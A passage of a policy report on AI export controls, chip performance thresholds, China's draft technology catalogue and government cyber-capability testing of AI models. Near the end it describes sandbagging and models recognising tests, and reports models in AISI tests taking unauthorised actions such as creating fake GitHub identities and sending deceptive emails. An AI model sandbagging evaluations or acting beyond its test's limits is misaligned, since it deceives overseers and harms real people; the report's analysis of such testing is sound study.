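*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the proposed first look. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would hold, until a researcher found a serious flaw in it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, and the standards body later withdrew it. An agency whose job is to break codes has a motive to delay repairs, and a first look would allow it to do so.

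The government has a reasonable case. A finding that doesn't exist can't be stolen, and the companies largely oversee their own security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it. These arguments make it fairly easy to defend a short pause while a laboratory secures its systems.

A long pause is much harder to defend. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also holds for cryptography, which nobody has established publicly, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

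Events in December also suggest that the government can get much of the protection it wants by controlling technical details. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national-security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency and the technology companies disclosed that some existing cryptography was weaker than previously believed, but did not explain how. Google and Mozilla brought their plans forward, and Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The announcement made bitcoin fall sharply, but defenders could start work without a description of the weaknesses. Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery therefore seems right, with an exception for briefly halting research when a laboratory cannot keep its results safe.

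### A decision sequence for a new finding

Someone in an agency or laboratory who has to decide what to do with a new finding can work through these questions in order. The early ones are about legal duties, and the later ones call for judgement.

1. **Does it concern nuclear weapons or the production of nuclear material?** If so, stop sharing it and ask the Energy Department whether it is Restricted Data. It makes no difference who produced it.
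2. **Does the government own or control it, or did someone produce it for the government?** If so, protect it and send it to the responsible agency for a decision on classification. If not, Executive Order 13526 doesn't apply, however dangerous the finding is.
3. **Has anyone filed a patent application?** If so, check for a secrecy order before saying anything in public. If not, the Invention Secrecy Act doesn't apply.
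4. **Is it already public?** If so, put the effort into repairs. Restrictions will mostly burden people who obey them.
5. **Will a foreign person receive it before publication?** Check the export rules for both shipments and staff, and check whether an earlier promise to withhold results has ended the exemption for fundamental research.
6. **Does it endanger a system that people use now?** If not, publish. If so, tell those who can repair the system, warn other users without giving the method, and hold the details until a stated date or event.
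7. **Could a thief take it, or could others find it soon?** A serious risk of theft justifies tighter access and perhaps a short pause. Likely rediscovery is a reason to speed up repairs and keep the research going.
8. **Is the government asking for more than the law requires?** Get the request in writing, with the responsible official, the reason, the exact work it covers and the date it ends.

Suppose a company's model finds a flaw, not yet public, in software that hospitals depend on every day. The flaw has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and the company paid for the work itself and has not applied for a patent. The company should restrict the details to the staff who need them, check the export rules before including foreign colleagues, and report the flaw to the software's maker. It can publish once the hospitals have had a fixed period to install the repair. If the maker has gone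 out of business and no repair is possible, the company should warn the hospitals and withhold the method until they have had time to replace the software.

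## Writing an entry that can be measured: chips, training compute and China's draft list

An agency that chooses export licensing has to describe the controlled item precisely enough that an exporter and an inspector, working separately, would agree on whether a product is covered. For the peptide synthesizer, a single figure in a brochure was enough. For AI, governments have looked for such a figure in the chips used to train a model, the amount of training compute, the size of the model and its place on public rankings. The chip figures have worked best so far, although BIS has had to revise them repeatedly because manufacturers found gaps in the rules.

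### How BIS scores a chip

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, so BIS scores a chip by how fast it can do that. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations.

TPP includes bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 4,992, so Nvidia can't change the score by choosing which speed to advertise. Where the results differ, BIS uses the highest one. Manufacturers also quote a doubled speed that assumes half the numbers are zeros and can be skipped, but BIS uses the ordinary figure.

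In October 2022, BIS required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the measure later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed condition made sense because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. The A100 met both conditions, with a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 that did arithmetic just as fast but needed no licence because its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. It then made a version of its next and much faster chip, the H100, for China. This chip, the H800, scored 15,824, more than three times the limit, but was still legal because of its slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

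BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023 and added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic circuits. Without a density test, a buyer could replace one A100 with three chips scoring 1,664 each and wire them together. The new thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres were these:

| TPP | Performance density | What a sale to China required |
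|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | The same |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which could then insist on a licence |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | The same advance notice |
| Anything lower | | Nothing under this entry |

The published specifications of five Nvidia chips show what changed.

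| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Free | Licence |
| L4 | 242 × 8 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The L4 has less than half the A100's score, but the density test covers it because its silicon is only about a third the size of the A100's.

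### Designing to the line

The H20 came out after the 2023 rule, and its specifications fit the thresholds closely. With a performance density of 2.9, it would have required advance notice at a performance score of 2,400, but it scores 2,368. At that score, it also had to keep its density below 3.2, which required at least 740 square millimetres of logic. The H20 has 814 because Nvidia used the full-sized H100 design and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity.

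Nvidia gave the H20 strong performance on everything the formula no longer measured. Its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the speed of the A800's, and it reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed matters a lot when a model is in use, because the chip repeatedly fetches the model's weights as it produces an answer. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running models, which became more valuable when developers began building models that reason at length before answering.

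Gaming chips have a looser rule, which applies only to those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored about 5,285. Nvidia switched off roughly a ninth of the chip's processing cores and sold the result in China as the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700.

All of this was legal, and it is hard to see how an agency could prevent it while keeping a clear rule. With an exact threshold, a manufacturer knows what it may build. BIS could add more measurements to the formula, but some features would still go unmeasured, and a vaguer entry would leave honest exporters guessing. Before publishing a formula, an agency can check which useful feature a manufacturer could improve without raising the score. In 2022 that feature would have been the H800's arithmetic performance, and in 2023 it would have been memory.

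A company that makes chips to another company's design may not know the finished chip's TPP, or may have to take the designer's word for it. In January 2025 BIS therefore told manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the strictest part of the entry. One way to overcome the presumption was to show that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The A100 has about 54 billion. Transistor count is a crude guide to AI performance, but a manufacturer can estimate it from the chip's area and the production process, without relying on the customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS has since narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

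### A second line for granting licences

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 after all. The letter also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, features the 2023 formula had left out. Officials relented that summer. In December President Donald Trump went much further by agreeing to sales of the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory.

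The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200 at over six times the processing power of the H20 and "nine times more" than the export thresholds permit. The first figure matches the specifications (15,824 / 2,368 = 6.7). The second holds only if the permitted maximum is 1,600, the score below which density doesn't matter. But the H20 was legal at 2,368, so a firm could sell a chip well above 1,600 by using more silicon. Anyone who quotes the limit as a single number has probably left out the density test.

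BIS put the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule kept the thresholds for needing a licence but replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions included third-party testing in the United States and a cap on the volume sold to China relative to American sales.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
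|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The figures suggest that officials set the threshold around products already on sale, just above AMD's chip and well below Nvidia's next generation. This is a reasonable way to get a clear line quickly, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to what China could do with the chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that H200 sales help Chinese firms in the short term to make up their shortage of computing power for training leading models. The arithmetic supports this, at least for firms that had relied on the H20, since they would need nearly seven H20s to replace each H200.

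The export entry now determines whether a company needs a license, and the review policy determines its chances of getting one. An agency can change the review policy faster than the entry, and without claiming that a chip has become harmless, but anyone who reads only the list would badly misjudge American policy. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said that policy could turn toward making deals with China or toward robust enforcement of the controls, but that something in between was more likely.

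### Counting rented chips

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. Until recently the chip entry did little to prevent this, because the chip went to a non-Chinese data centre and the customer received only computing power. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 treats a large enough rental as a forbidden use of the chip. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

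"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. Since TPP adds up across chips, the threshold is about 758 H200s or 333 B200s.

That is low by the standards of the largest laboratories. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is a peak of 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of the peak, so a customer exactly at the threshold could do about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. It would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in both the American and Chinese entries for models.

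But a developer could still train a capable model below that figure. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on 2,048 H800s, which come to 32.4 million TPP, nearly three times the new threshold. With 758 of these chips, which would stay under the threshold, the same run would take about five months. The threshold would slow a developer trying to repeat the best Chinese work of 2024 on rented machines, and it would come much closer to preventing one from training a leading model of 2026.

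BIS anticipated that customers might divide a cluster among several buildings, so data centres that share work and copy data as a single system count together, even if only digital links connect them. A customer could still rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators and run separate jobs on them, but if it connected them to train one model, they might well count together.

The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold two years after the sale, its owner or operator must get a licence then. Centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for a website's users.

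This entry is much harder to inspect than the chip thresholds. A customs officer can look up an H200's specifications, but applying the rental rule requires knowing who the data centre's customers are, who owns them, and how many chips each one can access. BIS requires data centres and exporters to investigate this, including indirect ownership. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by declining to ask. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027.

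BIS also added a simpler safeguard. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the parties file certain reports. A destination is easy to check, but the rule also burdens buyers in those five countries who have no part in smuggling.

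### The American entry for model weights

BIS's only general entry for AI models, 4E091, used training compute as its threshold. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order had used the same threshold to require developers to report training runs to the government.

A developer can estimate training compute before starting. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is:

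training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are in practice the same as the weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the chip does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct it. Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six operations times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens is about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

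The entry left out published weights and also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a buyer who was denied such a model could download a better one. This exemption was well drafted because it built foreign availability into the entry and would have raised the threshold without a new rule. If a developer had released open weights trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, weaker closed models would have become free to export.

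The exemption would have been awkward to apply, though. An exporter would have had to compare its model with everybody else's, and training compute is an unreliable basis for such a comparison. If compute were the only measure, nothing would have been exempted at first, because Llama 3.1 was among the largest open-weight models and its training used well under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A comparison based on performance might have exempted a large but badly trained closed model, provided the parties could agree on a test.

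Nobody found out how well any of this worked, because BIS abandoned the rule containing the entry just before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS published the entry in January 2025 and set 15 May as the main compliance date. On 13 May it announced that it would withdraw the whole rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, mainly about the limits on chips. The November 2026 rule on rented chips removed the entry from the regulations. The United States therefore no longer has a list entry for model weights based on training compute, just as China is proposing one.

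### What China's Announcement No. 48 says

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October, in three numbered parts with two annexes. It proposes additions to the catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. It also imposes an immediate duty to register exports of the technologies it would add, before the additions take effect.

The first part describes the 40 proposed additions, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI entries fall under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. In solar power, the controls also cover the key equipment that embodies a technology. In biomedicine, a company that licenses its technology abroad but keeps ownership gets an automatic licence or similar relief. In AI, the controls exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source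 release, academic papers or similar means.

The second part invites comments by email, fax or post until 15 November, and asks specifically about the technical indicators as well as the policy. By 28 October the ministries had not published an amended draft or final catalogue, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The registration duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect, regardless of the comment deadline.

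The measurable AI entries are in the first annex. In Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry spokesperson answers questions on revising the catalogue* (新华网, 2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that most of the listed technologies have explicit technical indicators. Token Runner gives the most important ones, with their codes. Codes ending in X mark restricted technologies, and codes ending in J mark prohibited ones.

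| Code | Technology | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 266504X | Large models | At least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |
| 266505X | Advanced agents | Figures of 20 steps in breaking down a task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools |
| 266506X | AI chip design and advanced packaging | For chip design, a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or below |
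| 266507X | Computing clusters | Technology for more than 10,000 accelerator chips |
| 266501J | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Where the training data came from |

A large model needs to meet only one of the three tests, and it can meet one without meeting the others. Many developers now use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. The formula for training compute includes only the parameters each token uses, called active parameters, while the model's size includes all of them. The first two rows below use published figures, and the last two are invented.

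| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Neither compute nor size |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Neither compute nor size |
| Invented model A | 2 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Size |
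| Invented model B | 1 trillion | 200 billion | 90 trillion | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Compute |

Model A is restricted even though its training used only about a seventeenth of the compute threshold. Chinese developers are short of chips and often use this design, so the size test could apply to their models before the compute test does.

DeepSeek-V3 passes both tests by a wide margin, and it was one of the strongest open-weight models when it was released. The top-ten test is meant for such models. A note in the annex defines a globally leading model as one that ranks in the top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

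The agent entry is the weakest of these. Developers can change the settings for the number of tools and simultaneous agents, and so can customers after delivery. An exporter could ship a system configured for 50 agents and let the buyer raise the number the next day. The number of steps depends partly on the task chosen for the test. A better entry would measure what the system can get done, though that needs an agreed test.

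The source of a model's training data is a different kind of criterion. Chinese law defines "core data" as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important parts of people's livelihood or major public interests. Inspectors can't reliably determine from a model's weights what data it was trained on, so enforcement would depend on the developer's records and on informants. To be safe, companies may keep anything that might be core data away from any model they intend to sell abroad, and the ministries may want them to do so.

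Some other entries describe a function. The spokesperson listed AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code among the 14 prohibited technologies, and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities among the 26 restricted ones. The vulnerability-finding system that the Wassenaar criteria handled badly comes close to both entries, because it finds flaws and writes exploits for them. An exporter would need to know where assistance with finding a flaw ends and generating malicious code begins, because exporting a restricted technology requires a licence and exporting a prohibited one is banned. By contrast, any plant engineer could apply the solar entry, which covers polysilicon plants with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year per production line.

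### What the draft treats as an export

The spokesperson said the general test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad meets that test. Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad also meets it, but may qualify for an automatic licence because the company keeps control. The controls on model exports do not cover online access or a lightweight version that runs on a user's device.

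As the spokesperson worded it, the exemption for online access applies to restricted models. The prohibited entry for core data expressly targets models offered as a service, so a company shouldn't assume it can safely sell such a model through an API.

The Chinese draft treats publication more carefully than American law, under which posting weights openly is generally enough to exempt them from controls. The draft exempts technology that is already public but counts a new open-source release of restricted technology as an export, for which the ministry promises an automatic licence granted more or less on filing. The practical burden may be small, but unlike American officials, the Chinese government would learn of the release beforehand and could slow the licensing procedure if it changed its mind.

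Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, chip manufacture abroad, participation in international standards work, and computing centres that Chinese firms build and run for themselves overseas. These licences make the thresholds less restrictive than they look. A developer could still make a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations available abroad through open release or an API. The main obstacle would be to selling it as a closed model for installation on a foreign customer's machines.

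### The registration duty

Since 16 October, a company has had to register on the ministry's online system before it exports any technology in the first annex. The ministry includes exports that had begun but were not complete on that date. Four events trigger the duty:

1. transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling a patent;
2. licensing technology held in China for use abroad;
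3. a change that puts the technology's owner or actual controller outside China;
4. any other case in which the ministry says, by notice or similar means, that registration is required.

The third trigger covers a foreign takeover in which no file leaves the country. The fourth lets the ministry cover cases the drafters didn't foresee, much as an American agency can by sending a letter to one company.

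The form lists the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and expected price. One form can cover several technologies going to the same recipient at once. Registration is not a licence, but it gives the ministries a record of actual deals that the proposed thresholds would affect, which industry comments would not. If nearly every registration concerned models just above 2 trillion parameters, the ministries would have good evidence for moving the threshold before it became law. BIS has to get that kind of evidence from company comments, which tend to be self-interested.

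On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration. *What is the "Chinese AI ban" about?* (上游新闻, 2026), from Upstream News, carried the post. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the registrations covered open release and overseas licensing. People outside China had been using DeepSeek's models all along. That two well-known companies completed registration within a week suggests that the ministries wanted to reassure the market, but it is weak evidence about how they would treat a smaller firm or a customer they distrusted.

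### How the measures compare

| Measure | Who can check it | How a firm can avoid it | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip score and density | Anyone with the specifications; a laboratory can test the chip | Redesign the chip, or improve a feature outside the formula | New chips pass a fixed line, so more and more products need licences |
| Computing power rented | The data centre, if it knows its customers | Use several unconnected suppliers, or hide the real owner | The same total needs fewer chips each generation |
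| Training compute | The developer, from its logs; others can only estimate | Train on another model's answers, or let the model compute for longer when it is used | Better methods get the same ability from less training |
| Number of parameters | Anyone who holds the weights | Build a smaller model and train it for longer | Small models overtake older large ones |
| Rank | Anyone, once the parties agree on the evaluations | Stay off the rankings, or time the delivery | The line moves by itself |
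| Source of training data | Mostly the developer | Keep poor records | The test itself doesn't age |

Chips are the easiest to control because the rule measures the same object that crosses the border. A smuggled H200 still has the specifications of an H200, so an inspector who finds one knows what it is. The measures for models lack this advantage to different degrees.

A developer can measure its training compute precisely, but outsiders have to estimate it. Suppose an inspector knows from electricity bills and purchase records that a company ran 25,000 H100s for 100 days on one model. At peak speed, the chips would have done 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 40 per cent of peak, the total is 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below the threshold, and at 50 per cent it is 1.07 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above it. Both percentages are plausible for a well-run cluster. To tell which is right, the inspector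 needs the training logs, which a dishonest company can alter.

Everyone also has to calculate the number the same way. Most developers follow the main training run with further rounds in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, and these rounds can use a lot of computing. A developer might also start from someone else's open-weight model and add only a little computing to an already large total. Others train a small model on a large model's answers. An entry that specifies only "10<sup>26</sup> operations" lets a lawyer argue each of these points in the client's favour. A competent entry would state whether the total includes the compute used for later training, whether it includes the compute used to train a borrowed model, and whether it includes the compute used to generate training data.

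Size is much easier to verify. An inspector with a copy of the weights can count the parameters in a few minutes, and 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up about four terabytes. But size is a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek-V3 performed well with a third as many parameters. A size threshold also encourages the same behaviour as the chip rules. If a 2-trillion-parameter model needs a licence and one with 1.9 trillion doesn't, Chinese developers with foreign customers will probably build the smaller one, with very little loss in performance.

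Rank is the only measure here that keeps up with the technology without anyone revising it. If ten better models appear, an older one drops off the list, and the exporter no longer needs a licence on that ground. But a company that signs a contract in March can't know whether its model will be in the top ten at delivery in June, and it might delay the sale until a few American releases push the model to eleventh place. The draft also leaves room for dispute over which evaluations are "mainstream", and a developer can avoid the list by keeping its model off public rankings until the sale is complete. Rank is also a weak measure if the aim is safety, because it compares a model with its rivals, and the eleventh-best model in a strong year may be more dangerous than the best model of the year before.

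China joins its three tests with "or", which covers some of these gaps because a model that does not meet one test may meet another. This also makes the entry broader. A huge but mediocre model would need a licence on size alone, and the automatic licences only partly correct for that. The withdrawn American entry joined its tests with "and", so it controlled a model only if the model passed the compute threshold and did not fall below the best open-weight model. That design restricts fewer models and wastes less effort on those whose equals are free to download, but it misses a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold.

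For a model entry, compute makes more sense as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet rank the model or test what it does. An agency could require developers to report any training run above a fairly low compute threshold and submit the model for testing, then base the licence requirement on the results. A mistake at the filter would then lead to an unnecessary test, whereas a mistake in the entry itself could block a sale or allow a dangerous model to be exported.

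## Testing what a model can do

An agency that uses compute only as a first filter still has to decide which models above the threshold are dangerous. It can test this directly by giving a model harmful tasks in a controlled setting and seeing whether the model completes them. Britain and the United States both run such tests. Since June 2026, under an executive order, the US government has used them to decide which models it asks to see before release.

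A capability test is a more direct measure of what officials fear than any count of chips or parameters. But it is harder to repeat, because the result depends partly on who runs the test and how hard they try.

### Turning a test into a threshold

Test designers start by choosing a harm specific enough to test, such as "taking over a small company's network without human help" rather than "cyber capability". Then they build tasks that represent that harm. The UK's AI Security Institute uses narrow tasks, each of which tests a skill such as reverse engineering, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Narrow tasks are easier to score, but an attacker has to combine skills, and a model that does well at each of them can still fail partway through a long attack.

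The pass level should correspond to an ability outside the test, and AISI partly achieves this by linking its tasks to human experience. Of the 70 narrow tasks in its comparison of open and closed models, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit people with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. If an agency set the pass level at half the tasks in the hardest group, it could tell a minister fairly accurately that a model above that level can do some of the work of a very experienced specialist. But that group has only eight tasks, so one lucky success would raise the score by 12.5 percentage points.

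The choice of tasks can matter as much as the pass level. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave several models the same two cyber tests, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports these scores in per cent:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
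| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open-weight) | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how powerful an exploit the model can build from it. CTF-Archive consists of "capture the flag" problems, which are hacking puzzles with a definite solution. A threshold of 50 per cent on ExploitBench would cover only Mythos Preview, while a threshold of 70 per cent on CTF-Archive would cover only GPT-5.5. Both are reasonable tests of hacking ability, so a developer whose model met either threshold would have grounds to complain.

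An agency also needs to know how much a model adds to what attackers already have, so it can compare the model with human experts and with models that anyone can download. AISI estimates that its main cyber range, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, while a full-length run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. The saving is large for a criminal gang with no experts but much smaller for a foreign intelligence service that employs hundreds. A run with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs for the price of one with Opus, although repetition doesn't help a model that can't get past a particular step.

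CAISI puts models that took different tests on a common scale, using a method that examiners developed to compare students and questions. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(difficulty − ability)/400</sup>)

If a model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task, a model 200 points stronger would succeed about 76 per cent of the time, and one 400 points stronger about 91 per cent. An agency could set a threshold a fixed number of points above the best open-weight model. But the method assumes that success at every task depends on a single ability, and the reversal between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggests that this is only roughly true.

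Chance also affects the result. Suppose that a model crosses the threshold if it completes a simulated attack at least once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time, so two identical models could get opposite results. Raising the number of attempts to 40 cuts that risk to 1.5 per cent, but it also gives a model with a true success rate of only 1 per cent about a one-in-three chance of crossing the threshold. A better rule would state a success rate and how certain the agency must be that the model exceeds it. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise enough. The agency must still decide how much risk of missing a dangerous model it will accept, since a rule that almost never misses one will restrict some harmless models.

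### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on ExploitBench, which has 41 browser flaws, and The Last Ones, which has 32 steps across a network of about 20 machines. Each run of The Last Ones was limited to 100 million tokens.

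| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws from which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome of an exploit, lets an attacker make the target run any program. Kimi K3 never achieved it on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, but its overall score was 32 per cent because the score also counts earlier stages, such as making the browser crash. An official who saw only the overall score might think the model could build a full exploit about a third of the time. The model might still be able to build one occasionally, since a model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would fail on all 41 flaws about one time in 20.

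Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model on these tests, which scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 in the simulated network. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could sometimes attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it a way in. These qualifications matter because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders included a route for the attacker to find.

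The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. This matters little for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

This evidence is useful to an agency that maintains a list because it arrived within a week and placed Kimi K3 between the best downloadable model and the best closed ones. But it couldn't have supported a fine distinction, because Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rested on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings drew on more tasks in more areas.

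### Why a score is only a minimum

A model's score depends on the tools, instructions and time that testers give it. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4 per cent, with a margin of 0.9 points, and the joint assessment gave it 24 per cent within weeks. With a threshold of 23 per cent, the model would have scored below it in the first assessment and above it in the second. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 per cent lower without its developer's prompt. On ExploitBench, CAISI allowed 300 messages per task, but an attacker could use more.

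AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because its staff made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Errors in these tests are mostly underestimates. A working exploit proves that a model can build one, but a model that fails might succeed with other tools or a larger budget. Test results are therefore a firmer basis for restricting a model than for declaring it safe.

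A test result may also become outdated when a model is updated but keeps the same name. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and found that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a harder range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Any entry based on testing would need a rule about which updates require a new test. Otherwise, developers could keep improving a model indefinitely while relying on one old result.

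Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once every strong model gets nearly full marks, a test can no longer separate a model just over the threshold from one far above it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's estimate of the longest cyber tasks, measured in expert working time, that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability. By February 2026 that length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and AISI's researchers found that the newest models were beginning to exceed the limits of the tests.

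Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Some have remarked in their written reasoning that a task looks artificial, and they have good reason to suspect a test when a company network has no defenders and a convenient route to its centre. A model that notices could act more cautiously than it would in real use, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Either way, testers would see an ordinary low score. They can look for inconsistent results, such as success on expert tasks and failure on beginners' ones, or change how realistic the setting looks and see whether the score changes. Neither check can prove that a model is trying. The problem is probably worse for tests of what a model is inclined to do than for tests of ability, because a model can pass a test of inclination just by behaving well when it recognises the test.

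Making tests more realistic also creates risks. During cyber tests in July 2026, AISI gave models internet access and turned off important safety filters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and began building new network controls. An agency that tests dangerous models therefore needs something like a secure laboratory, as well as people who can write good questions.

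### Executive Order 14409

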